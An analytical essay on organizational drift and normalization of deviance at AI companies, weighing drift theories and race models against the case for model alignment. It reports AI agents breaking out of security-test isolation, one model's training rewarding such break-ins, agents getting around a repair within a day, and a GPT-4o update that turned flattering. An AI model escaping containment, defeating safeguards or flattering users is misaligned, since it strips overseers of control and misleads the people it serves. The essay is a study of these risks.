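| Bing Chat launch | Safety board review on unpublished terms | Competition with Google | None shown | A support agent saw a complaint; OpenAI advised Microsoft to wait | None; a rushed decision |
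| Testing of GPT-4o and o3 | Promised specialized tests, but no minimum time | Competition | Six months, then a week, then days | Testers wanted more time | Rasmussen, in part |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Published rule against sycophancy | User approval | Unknown | Testers' unease reached the deciders | None; a misjudgment |
| ChatGPT's self-harm rules | 2022 guidelines | Disputed | Two revisions | Safety training weakened in long chats; unclear who knew when | Rasmussen, as use outgrew the tests |
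| Safety frameworks | Published thresholds and promises | Rivals | Many revisions, in both directions | METR and some staff knew a threshold was close | Vaughan, in part |
| Coding agents | Permission requests, code review | Effort | Less checking with experience | Many users knew of incidents | Rasmussen; Snook inside companies |
| Replit deletion | A user's written instruction | Unclear | None shown | None known | None; a missing lock |
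| Break-ins during security tests | Isolation from real systems | Convenience at OpenAI; otherwise unclear | None shown | Some OpenAI staff knew of the message board; Anthropic noticed nothing for months | Vaughan's structural secrecy at OpenAI; none at Anthropic |
| Halts of 2026 | Thresholds and internal standards | Competition, against public and staff concern | Movement away from the boundary | Leaders knew and acted | Rasmussen's counter-gradients |

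Only the cases on testing times, safety frameworks and coding agents include enough comparable decisions or measurements that drift could show clearly. Two revisions of the self-harm rules are too few to show this. The other companies may not have drifted, or may have drifted without leaving a public record.

Rasmussen's model fits the most cases, partly because it requires only a pressure and movement in its direction. Vaughan's theory also requires that people recognized a danger and came to accept it. The closest match to her theory at an AI company is Anthropic's decision to loosen its testing rules after judging its own lapses minor. Snook's theory requires groups that rely on one another's written procedures, and little data has come from inside companies where this is true of coding agents.

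The cases call for different remedies. Comparing each new rule with the original one would help against gradual loosening, but it would not have helped Replit, which had no lock on its live database in the first place.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms lead organizations to normalize deviance, and that AI companies have all four at once. Besides Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX, they draw on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

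Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and eventually people who urge caution have to prove their case. At AI companies, this pressure comes from commercial competition and from rivalry between the United States and China. The reports about GPT-4o's launch support this part of the argument well, though the halts of 2026 show that the pressure can be resisted.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, the company becomes more confident in both the model and the tests, and stricter tests become harder to argue for. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but it fits poorly because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. That model had no record of safe releases that could have created false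 confidence. Programmers who trust a coding agent because it has not yet deleted their files are a better example.

They see structural secrecy as the main problem at Three Mile Island. Operators had learned to handle small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them, so the information never reached people who could act on it. As evidence of it at AI companies, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. Resignations are better evidence of disagreement than of secrecy, because leaders may have heard the concern and rejected it. OpenAI's handling of the agents' message board is closer to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy.

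The fourth mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, occurs when a regulator and its industry become collaborators. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and managers at the agency overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism may be the most advanced of the four in AI, because companies write and enforce their own safety frameworks and most of the expertise needed to judge a model builds up inside them. AI companies have never had a strong outside regulator, so this weakness is serious but isn't erosion. Outside scrutiny grew in 2026, when METR read unredacted reports and six companies agreed to hire auditors.

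Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure the theory predicts, and that they mix companies with governments, whose incentives differ. They also admit that an engineer can measure a damaged O-ring but often cannot tell a worrying model behavior from a normal one. They think this last problem increases the danger, because people cannot correct a fault they cannot detect. It also makes the theory harder to test, because showing that a company has come to accept an anomaly requires identifying the anomaly first.

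### The review of 33 studies

To show that these mechanisms are general, Barkett and colleagues cite a review that they say found consistent evidence of them in every industry it examined. The review is more modest than that description. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33, which covered industries including healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail.

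Sedlar and colleagues found the papers by searching for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and kept only those that discussed the idea. The review therefore shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful, but not how common normalization is, because a study of a plant where it didn't happen would probably not use the phrase. Most of the papers presented no new data, with 21 relying on secondary sources, and seven of the rest were case studies. One person coded all the papers, and Sedlar and colleagues call the model they built from the results "preliminary and untested".

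The review's seven themes also only partly match the four mechanisms. They include production pressure and a lack of negative consequences, but not structural secrecy or the loss of independent oversight. The themes were spread unevenly across sectors. Growing used to risk came up in eight of nine papers on the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, but in only three of 14 on healthcare.

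### Dekker's drift into failure

The crash of a single airliner is better evidence that drift happens. In 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail failed. Without regular greasing, the nut's thread would wear away and the pilots would lose control of the plane. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the airline came to service the assembly less and less often.

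| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | About 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | About 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | About 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60 percent, but by 1996 it was more than seven times the manufacturer's figure. The interval between wear checks also grew, so any extra wear on the nut from less frequent greasing went longer without a check. Nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so the airline could not see a trend. At the last check, in 1997, the wear on this plane was exactly at the limit. A later measurement showed less wear, and the airline put the plane back into service.

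The account of the Zeebrugge ferry lacked dated steps like these. Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals, and that the regulator agreed to the changes in wear checks. But maintenance had fallen short of even the extended schedule. The screw recovered from the seabed showed no sign of adequate grease from its last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any.

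Dekker concludes that incident reports are a poor way to detect drift, because people report only what seems abnormal. A missed wear check at 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 it was allowed. The mechanic who last greased the assembly worked at night with a headlamp, reaching through panels barely wide enough for one hand. The job was always like that, so there was nothing to report.

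This is a problem for one remedy that Barkett and colleagues propose, an anonymous reporting system modeled on aviation's. But Dekker was writing about airlines, which are so safe that he thinks their accidents grow out of normal work. AI companies have not reached that level of safety. OpenAI's staff noticed agents behaving strangely weeks before the break-in, and a good reporting system might have brought those observations together. It would be less useful for a problem that everyone had come to expect, such as a short testing period.

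### Objections to drift as an explanation

Dekker's work has divided safety researchers, as Le Coze describes in *The 'new view' of human error* (2022). *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) dismisses drift as "a mystifying construct" that measures real work against an ideal of perfectly rational decisions. Several more specific objections matter for the AI cases.

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the changes that led to it. A post on the blog SafetyRisk, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, criticizes a case study that went back three years, in effect asking why it stopped there. Picking out changes this way can make chance look like drift. Suppose a company revises each of 20 practices three times, and each revision is equally likely to loosen or tighten the practice. The company has no overall drift, but the chance that at least one practice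 loosened all three times is about 93 percent (1 − 0.875²⁰). If an accident followed, an investigator looking for drift would probably find that practice.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when several layers of defense have holes at the same time. He argues that hindsight is a bias when people use it to assign blame, but a virtue when they use it to prevent the next accident, because it reveals what the people involved could not see. That is a good reason to grease the screw more often, but it does not show that the airline drifted, since one terrible decision in 1996 could have had the same result. A stronger answer is to rely on records that people made before they knew the outcome, such as Anthropic's log of policy changes, Willison's posts about his own habits, and the Financial Times report on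 OpenAI's shrinking test times, which appeared two weeks before the flattering update.

Accident studies also leave out organizations that drifted and came to no harm. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents "the most interesting and least useful objects of investigation", because studying only an accident can't show what made it unusual. They want researchers to observe ordinary work instead, and complain that the field adopts safety theories without testing them.

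Dekker concedes much of this. He writes that all open systems are continually adrift and, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, that organizations look messy inside no matter how close they are to an accident. If he is right, finding drift in a company is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose 1 percent of companies have a serious accident each year, and 90 percent of those companies had drifted, compared with 80 percent of the others. Learning that a company has drifted would then raise its estimated risk only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

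Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how often normalization ends in failure. Dekker's answer is more useful because he wants organizations to be able to recognize the boundary, steer back from it and recover if they cross it. On his view, some movement is certain, so what matters for an AI company is how far it has moved and whether it can turn back. The halts of 2026 are evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can turn back.

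Another objection, from Hollnagel, is that departures from procedure are often improvements. Dekker cites research that found that mechanics could not complete a third of aircraft maintenance jobs if they followed the formal procedures, and that almost all mechanics used unofficial documents. Their improvisation keeps planes flying safely, but it looks much like a dangerous shortcut.

We cannot tell which of the two it is from the departure alone. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes that hospitals use patient records to find out how common a practice is before they call it a deviation. This protects a nurse from blame for doing what everyone does, but a common practice can still be dangerous, so someone also has to measure its results. For programmers who no longer read every line of code, that means tracking how many faults reach users.

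Some of the AI cases were open decisions to accept more risk, but open decisions can still amount to drift if nobody weighs the total change from the starting point. Alaska Airlines, for example, extended its maintenance intervals openly. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it compared the new policy with the old one and explained why it preferred the new one, so calling that decision "drift" wrongly makes it sound accidental. The two testing rules that Anthropic loosened in October 2024 look more like drift, since its log does not discuss their combined effect.

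The last objection is that AI has no mature standard to depart from. Barkett and colleagues agree, and fear that whatever the industry does will become the standard. The aviation standard was not mature either. The manufacturer's greasing interval was an early estimate, and within a year of the first flights airlines were reporting more wear than predicted. The estimate was still a fixed point from which to measure movement. A company's own promises can serve the same purpose in AI, as OpenAI's commitment to specialized misuse tests does. But this method cannot detect drift in a company that promises nothing. Moving away from a first guess is also not necessarily dangerous, so comparing a company's conduct with its promises can reveal movement without measuring how much margin is left.

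### Measuring drift before an accident

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before an accident happens. Several could be collected from ordinary work at AI companies, and some of the information is already public.

| Measure | Possible sign of drift | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing days and testers per release | Less testing of models that are no less risky | Mainly press reports about a few OpenAI models |
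| Exceptions granted | The same exception renewed for release after release | Framework revisions, and the notable departures in Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Safety findings overruled | A rising share of objections that leaders reject | Individual cases, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o |
| Gap between written and actual practice | A wider gap at each spot check | Anthropic's review of its own compliance, and some data on users of coding agents |
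| Alerts dismissed | More dismissals after less investigation | OpenAI's account of June and July 2026 |
| Planted faults caught | A falling share caught | Anthropic's experiment with permission requests |

Most public evidence consists of single observations. Detecting drift requires the same measures at each release, and the company has to choose them in advance so that nobody can later pick the one practice in 20 that happened to loosen. Former employees' accounts can fill some gaps, and Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing those of safety researchers who left AI companies. But people who resign over safety are unlikely to be typical of the staff.

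A falling number of reported problems can be a bad sign. Sedlar and colleagues describe space shuttle research that found NASA logged fewer and fewer anomalies before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The researchers thought this was probably because staff had stopped counting familiar problems as anomalies. A company can check for this by recounting the anomalies in old records using the original definition. Anthropic did something similar when it searched its past security tests and found break-ins that nobody had reported.

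Percentages can mislead too. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals in software operations are shares of a whole, and that standard methods can mistake a safe trade-off between them for growing risk. If a company grows from 100 employees to 300 and its safety staff from 20 to 30, the safety share falls from 20 to 10 percent even though more people are working on safety. Whether that is drift depends on how much the safety staff have to check. Krasnovsky also warns that software changes so quickly that a fixed set of measures can be out of date before the rare accident it was meant to predict. AI companies face the same problem, because each new model needs some new tests.

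Planted faults avoid part of this problem, because they measure whether a check works instead of how long it takes. A company could give its testers a model with 20 known faults and count how many they find. If the testers normally catch 90 percent, they would catch 15 or fewer by chance only about 4 percent of the time, so a result of 12 would be strong evidence that testing had become weaker. The test would require new faults each time and testers who don't know which model contains them.

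Signals can also come from people outside the organization. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' reports to detect drift in hospitals, where staff may no longer notice what has become normal. Users could provide similar reports about AI companies' products, as Deepa Gupta did with her early complaint about Sydney.

Some secrecy is justified, since a full list of dismissed security alerts could help an attacker. That argument does not apply to the number of days a company tested a model it has already released, or to the number of safety objections its leaders overruled. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could collect both figures from the start, while they can still record an early baseline.

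## Does organizational drift make aligning the model less urgent?

If pressure can wear down the safeguards around any model, a better model may not make the public much safer. That worry leads to an argument about where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go:

1. Safety depends largely on safeguards outside the model.
2. Commercial and other pressures wear those safeguards down.
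3. Companies spend gains in model safety on greater speed and wider use.
4. The next unit of effort therefore does more good in organizations and regulation than in model-level alignment.

### Who holds which part of the argument

The first two steps appear in Dobbe's 2022 chapter, which takes from Leveson the lesson that a component's high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and from Rasmussen the idea that systems tend to move toward higher risk. Dobbe also repeats Leveson's view that good design can prevent this movement, or that people can detect it in time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the government-backed International AI Safety Report, argues that training a model on human feedback may make it more reliable, but that nobody can claim safety on that basis alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from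 disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that defenses against misuse must mostly be outside the model, though they added that aligning models is not useless. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) called alignment "only one part" of a broad portfolio of defenses. They consider society's resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central, a position close to the fourth step.

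In a 2023 overview, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed organizational risks among four sources of AI catastrophe, and recommended a stronger safety culture and several layers of defense. They also listed rogue AI, so the overview supports work on both problems. In 2025 Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies mainly on governments to use deterrence and limit the spread of dangerous AI.

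All of these authors want more attention to what surrounds the model. To conclude that alignment has become less urgent, they would also have to show that companies offset the safety gains from alignment by taking more risk.

### How much safety lies outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a phishing email, which may just contain a note that a project is due and a request to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To prevent this use, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary business emails, whereas an email scanner can check the attachment.

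Dobbe's examples show that a system's safety doesn't depend only on the quality of its model. Even with an unbiased crime-prediction model, police may make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests then become data for the next model. In aviation, a weather model can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

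These examples do not cover every kind of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also accepted that a model should refuse to produce some material in any context, such as child sexual abuse images. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

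The AI cases support working on both organizational safeguards and the model itself. A lock on Replit's live database would have protected it from any model, but GPT-4o's flattery ended only when OpenAI restored the previous model.

The argument about missing context has also weakened since 2024. A chatbot saw one request at a time, whereas an agent can read a whole project and look up what it does not know. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. They had enough information to stop, and better alignment might have led them to do so.

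### Why drift alone is a reason for more alignment

To illustrate how the two kinds of work interact, suppose the yearly risk is the chance that the model fails seriously multiplied by the chance that the safeguards miss the failure.

| Situation | Model fails | Safeguards miss it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Better model | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Better model, somewhat looser safeguards | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
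| Better model, much looser safeguards | 5% | 20% | 1% |

If safeguards loosen until they miss 15 percent of failures, half the gain is gone. At 20 percent, all of it is.

But it matters why the safeguards loosened. If competition would have pushed them to 20 percent anyway, the risk with the old model would have been 2 percent, and the better model still cuts that in half. The model's own behavior also matters more when the safeguards are less reliable, because halving its failures now removes a full percentage point of risk instead of half a point.

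Drift by itself is therefore a reason to align the model. The opposite conclusion holds only if companies loosen their safeguards because the model has improved.

Drift also weakens the case for some organizational work, because new checks erode under the same pressure as old ones. A company that adds a second reviewer may later let that reviewer skim, as it might have with the first. Measures that change the pressure itself, such as a liability rule or a regulator with the power to stop a release, are more likely to last, though regulators can yield to it too, as Rasmussen's account of the shipping industry shows.

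### How complete compensation is

Road safety has been studied the longest, and the results differ. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because better-protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seat belt use had reduced traffic deaths in the United States, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove more dangerously. In a 1980s trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them.

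Rasmussen's idea that drivers respond to how the car handles would explain part of this difference. A driver can feel better brakes on every bend but won't notice a seat belt's effect until a crash. If the same is true of AI, people will compensate most for improvements they notice in daily work. Willison stopped reviewing every line of code after he saw agents make fewer mistakes. Nobody sees in daily work that a model has become less likely to deceive its developers, so people may be less likely to relax their precautions in response, unless the improvement appears in a published test score that managers can notice and cite.

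Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* suggests that risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety technology but doesn't eliminate them. It mentions seat belts and bicycle helmets but gives no data. It adds that competition makes AI different, since companies can use extra safety to beat a rival.

No public study has measured risk compensation inside an AI company. A researcher would need to compare releases and check whether managers cut testing or loosened safeguards after a model scored better. Anthropic's figures on auto mode come closest, but they measure finished work rather than risk.

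Wider use can raise total harm even if every safeguard stays the same. If a model's chance of a serious failure halves on each task but people give it three times as many tasks, the expected number of failures rises by 50 percent. Wider use also brings more benefits, which skipping a safety check may not. But someone who wants to limit total failures needs to track the number of tasks as well as the failure rate.

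### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Economists and political scientists have studied compensation with models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

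The race depends on the number of teams, *n*, the maximum capability, *μ*, and enmity, *e*. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team hates to lose. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

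*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know every team's. The formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
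| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill twice as important (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

AI development races become more dangerous as more teams compete and safer as the teams become less hostile to each other. Knowing where teams stand in the race also tends to increase the danger, because a strong team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, while a team without this information has less reason to take risks.

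Armstrong and colleagues did not examine the effect of better alignment methods, but their model can be extended to do so, and the effect depends on the kind of method. Suppose researchers develop a method that halves the amount by which full safety lowers a team's score. This has the same effect as doubling *μ*. When each team knows its own capability, the chance of disaster in a race between two bitter rivals falls from 67 to 33 percent.

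Now suppose that researchers instead make models safer, so that a team that takes no precautions has a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster rather than none. Skipping precautions is now less dangerous, so the teams skip more of them. When nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. The method reduces risk only if it gives a team without precautions a better than even chance of avoiding disaster, because by then the teams have no precautions left to cut.

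Making precautions easier to take is therefore a safer goal for alignment research than protecting developers who don't take them, unless that protection is very good. The figures are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner and a single decision, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can lose customers over a bad one.

### Trager and his co-authors

The political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues studied the trade-off between safety and performance more directly. Modeling Cooperation, which built a web version of one of their models, explains how competition can cancel the entire reduction in risk from a safety advance. The advance lets a company build an equally capable system at less risk. But the company can also build a more capable system at the old level of risk, and if its rivals do that, it has reason to follow.

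The exception is a company that already pushes performance as far as it practically can. It cannot respond to a safety advance by pushing further, so the advance always reduces the risk. Alignment research may therefore help most where companies are least careful. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also makes systems more capable, which would let such a company push performance further and offset some of the reduction in risk.

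*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a strategic technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy its most capable version. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race. In one numerical example, if each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither state deploys its most capable version until it has fully mastered the technology. If research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk. As in the extension of Armstrong's race, a modest safety improvement can therefore increase the overall risk even when a large one would reduce it.

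In this model, lower enmity never increased the danger. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a chance may take more risks, and may become more careful once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar effect when people chose between safe and unsafe development.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped Armstrong's assumption that the highest score always wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety investment, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

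e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. The result on information also changes when luck plays a larger part. It can then be safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities, since many of them discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

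Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Both sides then invested less in safety, because each bore the full cost of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. AI companies are in this position, since even a company that is behind can cause an accident during testing.

### When rival companies stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two companies would push a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each company can stop at any time but cannot restart. Advancing raises its profits, but a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, they stop no later than the point where the yearly risk of disaster equals the rate at which advancing raises profits.

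Under this rule, better alignment can increase the total risk of disaster. Suppose that each year of progress raises a company's profits by 5 percent, whatever its rival does, and adds one percentage point to a yearly risk of disaster that starts at zero. Both companies stop after five years, by which point the total risk is about 12 percent. If better alignment halves the yearly risk at every stage, they continue for ten years and develop more advanced technology, but the total risk to the public rises to about 22 percent.

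Fudenberg and Koh then made stopping harder to observe and let each company suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each company waits to see the other stop. Their paper quotes Amodei as saying in January 2026 that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. Inspectors and treaties might let a company check whether its rival has stopped, which no alignment method can do, and this is a good argument for institutions even if alignment goes well.

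Ending competition would remove only part of the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that incentive into impatience for future rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals, and a monopolist would still have the first two.

In all these models, companies choose their risks knowingly, which in the terms used for Challenger is calculation rather than drift. Armstrong and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that teams might reach the dangerous outcome by repeatedly cutting precautions slightly in response to each other. A company could move that way without anyone calculating the total. But the models show only that full compensation is possible under certain assumptions, not that it happens. They also fit the halts of 2026 poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without any agreement that the other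 would stop too.

### The case for alignment first

Multiplying the chance that a model has bad goals by the chance that the safeguards fail assumes that the safeguards work equally well whatever the model does. A capable model with bad goals could look for gaps in them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that limits on what a superintelligent system can do are at best a temporary measure, and that people will eventually have to get its goals right.

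Suppose the model works around the safeguards in one in ten serious failures, and the safeguards miss 90 percent of those failures instead of 10 percent. The overall miss rate is then 18 percent, and the yearly risk in the earlier example rises from 1 to 1.8 percent. The risk falls to 1.35 percent if the company halves the miss rate for ordinary failures only, and to 0.9 percent if it makes both kinds of failure half as frequent.

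The July break-in partly supports this view, because the agents got around OpenAI's first repair within a day. But the safeguards were already weak, so the case does not show that such agents can defeat well-maintained safeguards. Pachocki's warning is more worrying. He says that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less useful, which is a problem even for a company that maintains its monitoring perfectly.

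In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind this argument. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. If they are right, most failures will be accidents and misuse, which ordinary safeguards can handle. People therefore disagree over priorities partly because they expect different things of future models.

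Alignment also makes carelessness less dangerous. Programmers who approve commands without reading them are safer if the agent rarely issues a harmful one. A company that ran only Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, would have depended less on catching the first cheat. As in the race models, this added safety may tempt people to be even more careless, but companies that are already as careless as they can be have little caution left to give up.

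Third, alignment research includes ways of measuring what models do. Rasmussen wanted organizations to make the boundary of safe performance visible. In AI, this depends on evaluations and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because its biological tests were inconclusive, and better tests might have made the old threshold easier to defend. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on tests that could detect dishonesty.

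### Drift inside alignment work

The people who align models work in the same companies and under the same pressures as those who maintain the safeguards, so drift can also affect how well the models are aligned. Alignment and organizational safety are therefore not as separate as the priority argument implies.

Training is one way a model can become less aligned. It made GPT-4o more flattering, and it rewarded break-ins by the research model responsible for most of the July attack. In both cases, OpenAI measured the change only later.

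Test standards can also drift. OpenAI, for example, reportedly ran specialized misuse tests only on older models. Barkett and colleagues warn that when a company has a stake in what its safety standards require, deviance can become normal even if everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose a company believes it has halved its model's chance of serious failure from 10 to 5 percent, but its tests have become easier and the true figure is 8 percent. Managers then relax the safeguards, so that these miss 20 percent of failures instead of 10, and expect the overall risk to stay at 1 percent. The risk actually rises to 1.6 percent, which is higher than before the model improved. Better alignment research could correct the 5 percent estimate, but only if the company gives researchers enough time to test and accepts their findings.

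Organizational controls also depend on alignment research. A regulator can't enforce a limit on deception without a reliable way to measure it, and an auditor with full access to a company can still miss a fault that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI's condition for starting its largest training run is better evidence of alignment from smaller runs. That condition requires both a rule that stops the work until the evidence exists and research that can produce it.

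### When each position is right

| Position | It is right if |
|---|---|
| Organizations and regulation first | Most harm comes from misuse and ordinary faults, companies use up most of each gain in model safety, and new rules change the pressure instead of adding checks that will erode |
| Alignment first | Models can get around safeguards in good condition, compensation is partial, or alignment makes caution much cheaper |
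| Both together | Pressure weakens training and tests as well as safeguards, and regulators need measurements that only alignment research can provide |

The evidence so far best supports working on both model alignment and organizational drift. It shows that pressure affects training and testing, but not that companies fully cancel out the safety gains from better models by taking more risks. The case for putting organizations first is strongest for products like Replit's and weakest for the most capable agents, which can search for gaps in the safeguards around them.

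The choice between working on alignment and working on organizational drift also depends on who is making it. An interpretability researcher may be of little use to a regulator, and a lawyer who drafts liability rules cannot easily switch to training models. More effort on one also doesn't have to mean less on the other. For example, the technical staff Anthropic moved to safety work in November 2026 had been making its models more capable.
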